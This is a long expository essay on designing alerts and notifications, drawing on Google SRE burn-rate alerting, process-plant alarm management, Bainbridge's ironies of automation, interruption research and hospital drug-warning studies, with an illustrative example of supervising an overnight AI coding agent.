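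In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, Rob Ewaschuk says a page should be urgent, important, actionable and real. He considers an alert broken if it is accurate less than half the time, and thinks even a 10% false positive rate deserves some attention. He wrote these rules after seven years of being on call, mostly for services at Google, and they later became the basis for a chapter in the company's book on running large systems.

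By this standard, the machine monitor in the earlier example is broken at its loosest setting, where 9% of alerts are real, and just short of acceptable at its middle setting, where 48% are. A fixed cut-off is convenient, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake.

Ewaschuk's best-known advice is to alert on symptoms, meaning harm to users, rather than on possible causes. Users care whether their requests fail, not whether a database server is down. Even an engineer who knows that a dead database causes failed requests should put the alert on the failed requests. She needs that alert anyway, because requests can fail for reasons nobody has thought of. If she adds another for the database, she will get two pages for one problem. A dead database may also harm nobody, perhaps because a colleague is retiring that server or another has taken over its work.

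Causes are still useful for diagnosis. Ewaschuk suggests listing any known faults in the text of the page, so that an engineer woken by failed requests can see at once that part of the user database is down. A faulty rule about a cause then adds a line for her to read but doesn't wake her.

Alerting on symptoms rather than causes suits websites better than refineries. A few hundred failed requests do a website little harm and are a reliable sign that something is wrong. The equivalent symptom in a refinery could be a fire, so nearly all of its alarms have to be about causes. Ewaschuk makes an exception for problems that give no symptoms until it is too late, such as a disk filling up, and that exception would cover most of a refinery.

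He also wants every page to require intelligence, with no "robotic, scriptable responses". Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, the chapter that grew out of his rules, gives an example from the early days of Gmail. Gmail ran many thousands of tasks, each serving a fraction of a percent of users. Its scheduler kept dropping tasks, and each dropped task set off an alert. Engineers built a tool to correct the scheduler, then argued about whether to run it automatically. Some feared that nobody would fix the underlying bug once it stopped causing trouble. Google regards this reluctance to automate as a warning sign, because it implies that the team doesn't trust itself to return and fix the bug properly.

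Alarm guidance for plants seems to recommend the opposite. One item on the Energy Institute's checklist is whether the response to an alarm is "simple, obvious and invariant", while Ewaschuk would treat an invariant response as a reason to write a script. Part of the difference is that some plant responses require physical work, such as turning a valve by hand. Plants also already have automatic shutdowns, and restarting a unit after one can take a long time, so an alarm gives the operator a chance to avoid a shutdown. An operator under stress will also make fewer mistakes with a prepared response than with an improvised one. Where none of these reasons applies, and the operator always responds to an alarm by pressing the same button on the same screen, Ewaschuk's question is a good one for plants too.

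Microsoft's training page *Reduce meaningless and non-actionable alerts* repeats much of Ewaschuk's list almost word for word. The rules are popular, but they are supported by experience and argument, and Ewaschuk calls them "a bit aspirational".

### Error budgets

The rule "alert on harm to users" doesn't specify how much harm justifies an alert. Large services fail some requests all the time, and a single failed request shouldn't wake anyone. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, shows how to calculate a threshold.

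A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliably a service works. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the other 0.1% may fail, and this allowance is the *error budget*. A service that receives ten million requests in that period could fail 10,000 of them and still meet its target.

Alerting whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed over the past ten minutes can produce many unnecessary notifications. Ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the error budget, the number of failures the service's target allows. Google calculates that an engineer could get 144 of these alerts a day, every day, ignore them all and still meet the target.

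A better rule looks at how fast the budget is going. The *burn rate* is the share of requests that are failing divided by the share that may fail. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so if traffic is steady:

share of budget used = burn rate × hours ÷ 720

Suppose a team wants to be alerted when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour. That is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. With a 99.9% target, it means 1.44% of requests are failing. At that rate, the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours. In a total outage the burn rate is 1,000, so the service uses up the 2% in about 52 seconds and the alert comes quickly.

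The one-hour average stays high after the problem is over. In one of Google's examples, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The hourly average crosses the threshold between five and six minutes in and stays above it for nearly an hour after the last error. An engineer who had already fixed the fault would still see an active alert, and might miss a new one.

Google therefore adds a short window, one-twelfth as long as the main one, and alerts only when the averages over both windows are above the threshold. The one-hour average shows that the problem has used enough of the budget to matter, and the five-minute average shows that it is still happening. In the example, the alert now stops within five minutes of the last error. The short window isn't enough by itself, because a burst of errors lasting a few seconds could trigger an alert.

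Google recommends three pairs of windows as a starting point for a 99.9% target, and its sample code adds a fourth, of 24 hours and 2 hours:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used in the long window | Whole budget gone in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | 50 hours | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | 5 days | Page |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | 10 days | Ticket |
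| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | 30 days | Ticket |

A ticket is an entry in a work queue that someone deals with during working hours. The problem in the third row uses up more of the budget than the one in the first, but it results only in a ticket because the team has days to respond. Plants also set an alarm's priority by severity and the time available to respond.

The formula is exact, but the 2%, 5% and 10% figures are judgement calls, which Google describes as reasonable starting points. They don't work well for services with very little traffic or a low reliability target. If a service gets ten requests an hour, its budget allows about seven failures in 30 days. A single failure makes that hour's error rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 and uses 13.9% of the budget, so one failed request is enough to page an engineer. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, which appears to be a slip.)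 With a target of 90%, the first row could never produce a page, because even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10. For small services, Google suggests generating artificial traffic, monitoring several services together, or accepting a lower target.

A bad target produces bad pages even when the alert calculations are careful. Google's Bigtable storage service once kept missing its target because of well-understood faults deep in the system. The team got so many alerts, most of them not urgent, that it often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed the target, turned off the email alerts, and used the time to work on the faults.

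Burn rates measure consequence and urgency, but not whether the engineer can help, so a team also has to check that. If an outside supplier has failed and there is no alternative, the budget burns just as fast, but the engineer who is woken can't fix the problem.

### What supervisors lose when the alerts stop

If a plant or software team applies all this well, its supervisors will hear from the system only when they must act, but they may then be in a poor position to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the standard statement of this problem.

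Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the hard parts, while removing the practice that made the hard parts possible. An operator who runs a process by hand always has a picture of it in his head, including what he has just done and what he expects next. That picture takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is doing something else when an alarm sounds has not had time to build that picture. He also has to take over when something is already wrong, which needs more skill than usual, and his skills have faded because the machine normally does the work.

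Bainbridge observes that an operator who gets frequent alarms will have plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. The most successful automated systems rarely need an operator to intervene, so they may need the most spending on training.

This objection doesn't justify keeping useless alarms. Bainbridge also warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and that staging extra failures to keep operators alert would make them distrust the system. An alarm that requires no action doesn't give operators practice in acting, but it could still tell them something about the state of the plant. The actionability test has to answer that part of the objection.

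Information that doesn't deserve a notification usually goes on displays and in summaries, which people can look at without being interrupted. Google, for example, keeps a dashboard of current problems that are too minor for a page. But unlike an alarm, a display doesn't prompt anyone to look at it, and Bainbridge doubted that people would keep looking. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source where very little happens. She expected operators not to watch a screen if the automation hardly ever failed, and noted that people made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

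The Energy Institute's guidance, meant for companies that are cutting their alarms, sometimes by a factor of ten, and don't want operators to lose track of the plant, partly supports this answer. It describes alarms as only one of the ways operators know what is going on, along with shift handovers, process displays, cameras and conversations with colleagues. It also suggests that a well-designed overview of the process might have helped the operators at Milford Haven, who never worked out what was happening to the plant as a whole.

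But the guidance also warns against removing an alarm merely because it requires no physical action. Some alarms help operators make better decisions later in a developing situation. Others look redundant because a display shows the same information, but an operator who has worked with one for years may use it as a cue to check for other signs of a particular fault. In very complex plants, operators may recognise a situation from the pattern of alarms without dealing with each one separately. Someone who reviews alarms individually could remove part of a pattern without knowing it existed.

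Neither the guidance nor Bainbridge's paper, which combines argument with other people's experiments, measures how much awareness operators lose when alarms are removed, but the warning is specific enough to act on. Before removing an alarm, a team can ask operators what they use it for and put that information somewhere they already look. EEMUA's lower-ranking "alerts" suit this purpose because they cover events that are worth knowing about but may need no response. To maintain skills, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, and any message is a poor substitute for either.

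The objection matters most when there is little time. Bainbridge thinks manual shutdown can work if the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening, but that failures that happen within seconds need an automatic response. A web engineer can often spend ten minutes with a dashboard while some requests fail. In the actionability test, "the time available" must therefore cover the time it takes to catch up. In the steam generator illustration, the operator needed four minutes. If he had heard nothing from that part of the plant for a month, he might need nine, and a team that had assumed four for all its alarms would have kept some that nobody could answer in time.

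### Alerts that ask someone to investigate

Some alerts are worth having even though the only sensible response is to find out more. A BP rationalisation record describes an alarm that sounds when something blocks the beam of light a gas detector shines at its sensor. There may be no gas, but if there were, the detector could miss it. The recommended response is to tell a field operator to investigate the cause, and the record also covers what to do if the operator can't fix it immediately.

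The field operator's visit counts as a response because it can change the outcome. For example, he may find a tarpaulin in front of the detector and move it. Watching the control system work, which Emerson rejects as a response, changes nothing. If "look into it" always counted as an action, almost any alarm would pass the rule about responses. A team can check whether an investigation counts by asking what the investigator might find and what he would do about it. If every possible finding leads to the same decision, there is no reason to send him.

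The investigation also has to be worth the time it takes, like any other response. If each visit takes 15 minutes and one visit in 20 finds a blocked detector (illustrative figures), the plant spends five hours for each blocked detector it finds. That seems reasonable for a device that protects people from gas.

Early warnings are harder to judge, because the evidence is weakest when there is the most time to act. Google's rule is never to send an alert just because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow kinds of security work. But Bainbridge describes failures whose only early sign is something a bit weird. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller can keep its level steady by letting in more and more liquid. The level looks normal until the inlet valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An alert on the symptom, a falling level, would come too late.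 Bainbridge concludes that the automation should also watch for unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening wider.

Not every unusual movement should interrupt someone. Ewaschuk uses two rules for a similar problem, a service running out of storage or some other quota. If usage is above 90% and will reach the limit within four days at the current rate, the engineer gets a ticket or a line in a daily report. If usage is above 80% and will reach the limit within four hours, the engineer gets a page. The first rule should catch most cases while there is still time to investigate in the morning. For the leaking tank, a drifting valve could likewise trigger a request for an inspection during the next shift, with an alarm only if the valve is likely to be fully open before then.

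## Digest, watch and alert: three ways to deliver a notification

The leaking tank can produce both an alarm that needs immediate attention and an inspection request that can wait for the next shift. So after deciding that an event deserves a notification, a designer still has to decide whether the notification should interrupt anyone and, if not, where the supervisor will see it.

### The three modes

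In *digest mode*, the system collects notifications and delivers them together at a set time, like a monthly bank statement. In *watch mode*, it follows a named item or condition, shows its state on request and reports specified changes without interrupting, like the tracking page for a parcel. In *alert mode*, it interrupts the supervisor immediately, like a call from a burglar-alarm company, and the supervisor is expected to acknowledge the alert or act on it.

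| | Digest | Watch | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Something worth knowing that needs no response before the next delivery | A specified change in a named item or condition | An event that needs a response sooner than the supervisor would otherwise look |
| Longest acceptable delay | Until the next scheduled delivery | Until the supervisor next looks, when the state shown must be current | The time available minus the time needed to respond |
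| Interrupts? | No | No | Yes |
| Expected response | Reading it | Looking when convenient | Acknowledging it or acting |
| If nobody responds | The item stays in the record | The change stays on display, and becomes an alert if the condition gets urgent | The system tries again, tells someone else or falls back on a safe default |
| What silence means | Nothing, until a digest is due | None of the specified changes has happened | Nothing needs doing now, if the alerting works |

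The longest acceptable delay for an alert is the time before damage begins minus the time the operator needs to respond. In the steam generator, damage began 12 minutes after the water ran low and the operator needed four minutes to respond, so an alarm more than eight minutes after the water ran low would have come too late.

The row about nobody responding is easy to leave blank, in which case the software's default applies. A hospital in Shanghai made the choice explicitly for its prescribing system, which flags doubtful prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a doctor disagrees with a warning and writes down a reason. If a pharmacist is online, the system sends them the prescription, and if they don't reply within 30 seconds, the system issues it. Of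 1,384 prescriptions that went to a pharmacist, 295 timed out. That default keeps a queue of outpatients moving, but it would be a bad one for a lethal dose. For its most serious category, the hospital requires the doctor to revise the prescription before the system will issue it.

Silence can be ambiguous in all three modes. A missing morning digest may mean that nothing happened overnight or that the program that writes it crashed. Sending a digest even when it is empty removes the doubt and takes almost no effort. A watch page can freeze and keep showing yesterday's figures, so it should display the time of its last update. Misreading silence is most dangerous with alerts, because supervisors rely on that silence to get on with other work.

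No standard defines these three terms, and other people use the same words differently. EEMUA ranks "alerts" below alarms. Hospitals haven't agreed on terms either. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes a literature review that found no clear consensus on how many severity levels drug warnings should have or what to call them.

### Where existing schemes fit badly

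The categories that software teams use come closest to the three modes. *Alerting for Distributed Systems* (Rabenstein, 2016), a talk by an engineer at the music service SoundCloud, sorts monitoring output by the response it calls for. Engineers act on a page immediately and on a ticket eventually, and they use a log entry only for diagnosis. Google's engineers reserve the word "alert" for pages, while users of Prometheus, a monitoring program, apply it to all three.

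A page is a notification in alert mode. A ticket is harder to classify because it doesn't interrupt anyone, but unlike a digest, which a person can read and forget, it requires somebody to do the work and close it. SoundCloud sent some of its tickets as email, which Rabenstein marks with a frowning face on his slide, presumably because an email can get buried in an inbox without anyone noticing that the work isn't done. A log entry doesn't notify anyone. Dashboards partly serve as watch mode because they show the current state, but someone who isn't looking at them usually won't learn of a change.

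In watch mode, the system does the watching, but when American weather forecasters issue a "watch", the public does. NOAA's *Your guide to advisories, watches and warnings* explains that a winter weather watch means the risk has risen but the timing, the place or the event itself is still uncertain. People in the area should check the forecast often. A weather warning is closer to alert mode because the National Weather Service issues one when hazardous weather is occurring, imminent or likely, and tells people to act now.

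According to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Advisory, Watch, Warning*, an advisory covers conditions less serious than those for a warning. It differs from a warning in severity, whereas a watch differs from a warning in certainty, so the three terms don't form a single scale. The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Proposal* reports that "advisory" is the term people understand least and that they often confuse it with "watch". The proposal was to keep two levels, one for preparing and one for taking action, and to put everything else in plain-language statements.

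Withdrawing an alert term takes a long time. The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project* (2023) announced that plain headlines would replace advisories no earlier than 2025. In September 2026, the agency's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) still referred to "Watch, Warning, and Advisory" products.

Phones sort notifications by how much they may intrude. iPhones have four interruption levels, which are passive, active, time-sensitive and critical. Android apps group notifications into channels, each with an importance setting that the user can change. These levels mostly control how a notification sounds and appears on the screen, and whether it can get through on a silenced phone. They don't specify what the owner should do or what happens if she does nothing. A passive notification is silent, like a digest item, but it still arrives separately.

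Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 smartphone users for *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver* and heard that important messages got lost among shopping recommendations. Some hesitated to cut the volume for fear of missing something. One who muted an app kept opening it to look for new messages. She could no longer take silence to mean that nothing had arrived, so she had to do the checking that watch mode would have done for her. Earlier research that Hsu and colleagues review found that people consider few types of notification both important and time-sensitive, so apps probably use alert mode much more often than they need to.

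LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, sorts messages by what the agent needs from a person. Chase (2025), in *Introducing ambient agents*, describes agents that work in the background and respond to events such as incoming email, without waiting for someone to type a request. They contact their user in three situations:

- *Notify*: the agent flags something that it can't act on itself, such as a document awaiting the user's signature.
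- *Question*: the agent lacks information it needs to continue, such as whether the user wants to attend a conference.
- *Review*: the agent has prepared an action risky enough to need approval, such as sending an email, and the user can approve it, edit it or send it back with comments.

This is a useful list of reasons for contacting someone, but it doesn't settle how soon to do it. A question about a conference next year can wait for a digest, unless registration closes that day. Chase says that when his team sent everything through Slack, a workplace chat program, a backlog grew after a few unanswered messages and people lost track of it. The team then built a separate inbox that lists every open exchange with an agent. When Chase wrote, sorting by priority was planned but the inbox sorted only by time, so a user with 30 open items had to read them to find the urgent one.

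### McFarlane's four methods

An alert that interrupts someone at once can take over the screen or light a small lamp. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four ways to interrupt someone, using the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents search for information that might affect its mission.

With *immediate* interruption, an agent interrupts as soon as it finds something, and the operator has to stop steering and deal with it. With *negotiated* interruption, the agent signals that it has something, and the operator decides when, or whether, to look. With *mediated* interruption, a go-between, such as software that estimates how busy the operator is, controls when the agent can interrupt. With *scheduled* interruption, the agents hold everything until a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes.

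McFarlane compared the four in an experiment with 36 people. They played a video game in which diplomats jumped from a building and the player moved a stretcher to bounce each one three times to safety. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 puzzles appeared. In each puzzle, the player had to match a shape by colour or outline. The puzzle covered the whole game, which kept running underneath.

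In the immediate condition, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated condition, it flashed up for 150 milliseconds and returned when the player pressed a key. The mediated condition held puzzles back while many diplomats were in the air, up to a limit, and the scheduled condition released them every 25 seconds.

One participant saved 80 of 118 diplomats over two trials without interruptions. When puzzles interrupted the task, the same participant saved 65 under negotiated interruption, 46 each under immediate and mediated interruption, and 39 under scheduled interruption. The group as a whole also saved the most diplomats under negotiated interruption and the fewest under scheduled interruption, but other methods were best on other measures.

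| Goal | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Finishing all the puzzles | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Doing the puzzles promptly | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Users' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

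McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate interruption is better where small differences in promptness are critical. Seventeen people preferred negotiation, but the other three methods each had at least five supporters. People also tended to play best with the method they liked most, although their opinions of their own skill at handling interruptions didn't predict how well they played. These results are a reasonable argument for letting supervisors choose the method, at least where promptness isn't critical.

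Alert mode corresponds to immediate interruption, and digest mode corresponds to scheduled interruption. Watch mode resembles negotiation because the person decides when to look. Mediation is a way of choosing among the modes. McFarlane, drawing on earlier research, notes the drawback that someone then has to supervise the mediator.

The poor result for scheduling is only weak evidence against digests, because every puzzle needed an answer and all were equally important, whereas a digest should contain things that need no prompt response. The puzzles also came every 3.4 seconds on average, close to the rate of alarms at Milford Haven, and a digest covers hours rather than 25 seconds. But the experiment does suggest that if a designer puts urgent work into a digest, people will do it late and leave some of it undone.

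### An agent working overnight

Suppose a programmer sets an AI coding agent to work at 10 p.m. and plans to look at the results at 8 a.m. During the night, five things happen. (The example and its figures are illustrative.)

| Event | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes a subtask | Digest | She will want to know, but there is nothing for her to do |
| A test fails, and passes when the agent retries it | Digest, as part of a count | The agent has already dealt with it |
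| Spending nears its limit | Watch, changing to alert if the money will run out before she next looks | Whether she needs to act depends on how fast the agent is spending |
| The agent needs permission to change a production database, the live one that customers use | Alert, if the rest of the night's work depends on it | Only she can decide, and the agent can't continue |
| The agent's status signal stops | Alert | She no longer knows what the agent is doing |

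Failures of the retried test are counted together because one means little, while forty in a night would suggest that the test is unreliable. The supervisor can see the total in a single line in the morning.

At 2 a.m. the agent has spent $80 of a $100 limit and is spending $2 an hour. It would reach the limit at noon, four hours after she is back at her desk, so the figure belongs on a status page. At 3 a.m., with $82 gone, the agent gets stuck in a loop and starts spending $9 an hour. The money will now run out at 5 a.m., and the event moves from watch to alert. In general, a watched condition should become an alert when

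time of expected harm − time needed to respond < time of the supervisor's next look

A fixed threshold of 80% would have woken her at 2 a.m. for nothing, and one of 90% would not have alerted her until almost 4 a.m. Ewaschuk's rules for storage quotas avoid both problems by using the rate of use as well as the level.

The value of the alert also depends on whether the limit stops the agent. If the agent stops at $100, the loop wastes $18 and five hours of the agent's time (two in the loop and three idle until 8 a.m.), and she may well prefer to sleep through it. If $100 is only her budget and the agent can spend past it, the alert is worth having.

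Whether the permission request should wake someone is a closer call than it looks. The database stays unchanged while the agent waits, so the default is safe. If the agent has other work to do, the request can go at the top of the morning digest. A person woken to review a database change is probably not the best judge of it.

The status signal is a short message that the agent's software sends every minute or so to show that it is still running. A separate program has to monitor it, since a crashed agent can't report its own crash. That program might wait for three missed signals before raising an alert, so that a brief network fault doesn't wake anyone. The programmer can't tell from the missed signals whether the agent has crashed, which may be harmless until morning, or is still running but has lost its connection to the monitor, which may not be. The programmer also can't rely on the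 absence of other alerts, since a missing spending alert could mean either that spending is fine or that nothing is measuring it.

In LangChain's scheme, the database request is a "review" and the other four events are all "notify", even though one of those four can wait until morning and another is urgent enough to wake the supervisor.

### Tiered warnings in hospitals

Evidence that separate levels change what people do comes mainly from drug-interaction warnings. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same checking service. Only one displayed warnings differently according to severity. The records covered 71,350 warnings over a year.

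Doctors complied with 29% of warnings at the tiered site and 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%. The tiered site used *hard stops* for those warnings, meaning that the software wouldn't accept the order, so the 100% doesn't measure doctors' attention. The figures for moderately severe warnings are more informative, and they were again 29% and 10%. But the study didn't assign the tiers at random, and two hospitals differ in many ways besides their software.

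Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its home-made outpatient record system with a commercial one in 2015. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the change. In the old system, the most severe warnings were hard stops, the middle ones opened a box that required a reason, and the mildest were a line of text that needed no response. In the new one, all three levels interrupted the doctor and differed only in colour, icon and label.

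Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100% to 8.4%, but the 100% came from hard stops, which doctors could not override. Acceptance of the middle tier, which doctors could override in both systems, fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Some of that drop is because the new system warned about more drug pairs, including less important ones, and interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. But acceptance also fell for pairs that both systems warned about. For citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (a stomach drug), it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

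In March 2016 the hospital hid the mildest warnings unless a doctor asked for them. This halved the interruptions, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle one. Volume therefore seems to explain only a small part of the fall, although doctors who had already stopped trusting the warnings might not have regained that trust in six months. Wright and colleagues think the way the warnings fitted into doctors' work mattered more. The new system showed warnings late, when doctors were signing their orders, and let doctors dismiss a whole batch with one click. They also list the lack of distinction between severe and mild warnings as a likely cause, but nobody can separate its effect from the rest.

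At the Shanghai hospital, doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert required a revision. Tang and colleagues found that doctors withdrew or changed 0.99% of flagged prescriptions after reminders, 54.2% after warnings and 96.91% after mandatory alerts. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the alert format doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, reminders interrupted doctors about 52,000 times in a year and led them to withdraw or change about 500 prescriptions. Notifications that people ignore 99% of the time are good candidates for a digest.

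### A warning that doctors could hardly refuse

If demanding more of people gets more compliance, that is a reason to make every important warning a hard stop. Strom and colleagues tested a hard stop in a trial reported in 2010, using a warning about two drugs that are dangerous together. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole slows the body's removal of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, so the combination can thin the blood too much.

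According to Penn Medicine, which ran the trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to a "nearly hard stop" warning or to the existing arrangement, which relied on pharmacists. The clinicians' orders set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as good if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. With the new warning, 57.2% of responses were good, compared with 13.5% without it.

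By that measure the warning was a great success. But the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had experienced delays in getting drugs they needed immediately. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin.

The measure counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient was an exception to the rule. A doctor may wrongly dismiss a warning when she is tired or in a hurry, but a hard stop leaves the decision to whoever wrote the rule, who has never met the patient. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* reports Strom's view that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is an order for isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

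Combining warfarin with this antibiotic evidently doesn't meet that standard. Wright and colleagues report that the old system at Brigham and Women's put the pair in the middle tier, where a doctor could go ahead after giving a reason.

### Priority inflation

Priority levels help only while few notifications are in the top one. *Priority inflation* is the gradual movement of notifications into the highest level, until people can no longer use that level to decide what to do first.

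In process plants, the conventional target is for about 5% of the alarms that operators receive to be high priority, about 15% medium and about 80% low (VanCamp, 2016, *Alarm Management By the Numbers*). In VanCamp's sample report, action is needed when more than 15% are high priority or more than 25% are medium. VanCamp markets alarm-management products for Emerson, but he takes these figures largely from the industry's standards and guides.

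According to the same publications, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. That makes 144 alarms in a 12-hour shift, of which about 7 would be high priority and 22 medium. If half were high priority, there would be 72, or one every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre estimates that an alarm takes ten minutes to deal with, so the operator would spend the entire shift on high-priority alarms and never reach the rest.

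VanCamp gives several causes. Some plants never set priorities and leave every alarm at the default. Others use priority to sort alarms by type, with one level for environmental problems and another for product quality. Some review teams judge an alarm by the worst outcome that could follow from it. Almost any alarm can end in disaster if the operator fails to respond, the automatic protection fails and somebody makes another mistake, so teams should judge the direct consequence instead.

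Fear of blame probably pushes priorities up, just as it encourages loose alert thresholds. People also tend to feel that a serious event deserves a lot of noise. Rabenstein recalls a complete SoundCloud outage that triggered a single page, which was enough to get an engineer to respond. Someone still wrote in the review that such a bad outage should have triggered more pages.

The 80/15/5 split is based on the experience of the companies that wrote the guidance, and VanCamp says that the published targets need more research into how operators perform. A plant where 20 of every 100 alarms are high priority could also reach the 5% target by adding 300 trivial ones. Its report would look better, but its operators would have four times as many alarms to handle. The percentages are therefore useful only with a limit on the total number of alarms.

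## Filtering and grouping signals before anyone is told

A plant can often cut the number of alarms that sound without deleting any, because a few repeating alarms cause much of the noise. VanCamp writes that in many control systems, ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of the alarms. In his example, one instrument produced 15%.

Software between the sensors and the supervisor can reduce these repeated signals to a few notifications. Every technique for doing this discards some information, which the supervisor occasionally needs.

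### Deadbands and start delays

A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A *deadband* prevents this by using one limit to start the alarm and another to clear it. Suppose a tank alarm starts at 80°C and clears only at 76°C. If successive readings are 81, 79, 81, 78, 81 and 75, the operator gets one alarm instead of three.

But the operator can no longer tell from the alarm whether the tank is above 80°C or has cooled to 77°C. If it settles at 77°C, the alarm stays on although nothing is wrong, and a later rise to 81°C triggers no new sound, even if it has a different cause. VanCamp lists overly wide deadbands among the causes of "stale" alarms, typically those that have been on for more than a day.

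A *start delay* holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time, so a momentary spike produces no alarm. But it can also hide a real fault that occurs in short bursts. With a 20-second delay, a failing pump that cuts out for 15 seconds every minute would never set off its alarm. Many control systems also offer an *off-delay*, which keeps an alarm on for a while after the reading returns to normal. With a one-minute off-delay and no start delay, the same pump would produce one continuous alarm, which better reflects the ongoing fault.

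### A 19-second delay in intensive care

*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) reprints a 2009 study in which Görges and two colleagues estimated how many hospital alarms a short delay would remove. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of patients on ventilators in a 12-bed intensive care unit in Utah and logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour.

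The researchers called an alarm "effective" if qualified staff acted on it within five minutes of its end. They called it "ignored" if someone qualified was in the room and did nothing, or if someone silenced it from the nursing station and nobody acted, and "ineffective" if nobody qualified was there or came. Only 23% of alarms were effective, and most of those concerned equipment, such as an infusion pump that needed restarting. About 5% led staff to do something for the patient.

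Half the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. A 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed 67%. The researchers also considered having the system recognise routine care, such as washing a patient or suctioning an airway, which had caused 152 useless ventilator alarms. The 19-second delay alone would have cut the ignored and ineffective alarms from 934 to about 307, and adding recognition of routine care would have cut them to 274. Recognising routine care would have removed only about 33 more, presumably because most of the alarms it would catch were short enough for the delay to remove.

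The researchers calculated these percentages from the recorded length of each alarm, without delaying any alarms, and included only those that nobody acted on. A 19-second delay would also remove any useful alarm shorter than that and postpone all the others. "Ineffective" describes what the staff did, not what the patient needed. If a patient's oxygen level dropped for 15 seconds and nobody came, the alarm counted as one worth removing, even if somebody should have come.

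In a real emergency, the delay means nurses hear the alarm 19 seconds later. That may be worthwhile for most alarms. In the video study by Bonafide and colleagues, intensive-care nurses took minutes longer to respond after many useless alarms. If having fewer of these alarms cut response times by even half a minute, nurses would arrive sooner despite the delay, but the study couldn't show that the alarms caused the slower responses.

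Delaying alarms to reduce their number is a much worse trade-off when a patient's heart has stopped. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a physician's commentary on the study, suggests that the delay might be safe if alarms for crucial events, such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing, still sounded at once. That seems right, and it means choosing a delay for each type of alarm. Görges cites earlier work in which a six-second delay halved the alarms from pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays*, looked for patterns in monitoring data from operations, aiming to make the delay adaptive.

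A start delay reduces the time available to respond. In the steam generator example, the operator had eight minutes to spare, so a 19-second delay would make almost no difference.

### Duplicates, consequences and expected alarms

Deadbands and delays treat each signal separately. When one fault produces several different alarms, the software has to know how they are related.

The simplest way to group signals is to merge duplicates. If a sensor reports the same fault 60 times, the software can show one entry with a count of 60. This is safe as long as the signals really are duplicates, but the software can only compare their labels. Two leaks in the same room might both appear as "leak, room 4", and the operator will then repair one without knowing why the alarm is still on.

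One alarm can also be a consequence of another. In VanCamp's example, a pump stops unexpectedly and sets off alarms for pump failure, low flow and low pressure. The operator needs only the pump failure alarm, so the system can suppress the other two while that alarm is active. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate requires this suppression, except for a small set of key alarms that must always be visible. However, a burst pipe also causes low flow and low pressure, so if the pipe has burst as well, the system suppresses those signs of the burst as consequences of the pump failure.

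Some alarms are expected in a particular operating state. During an emergency shutdown, for example, pumps should stop and pressures should fall all over the plant. Under the Norwegian guidance, the system suppresses those alarms and keeps the ones that show something going wrong with the shutdown, such as a valve that fails to close. The guidance also suggests alarms for expected events that don't happen. This works only if the system has identified the state correctly, so the guidance forbids suppression that depends on an unreliable signal.

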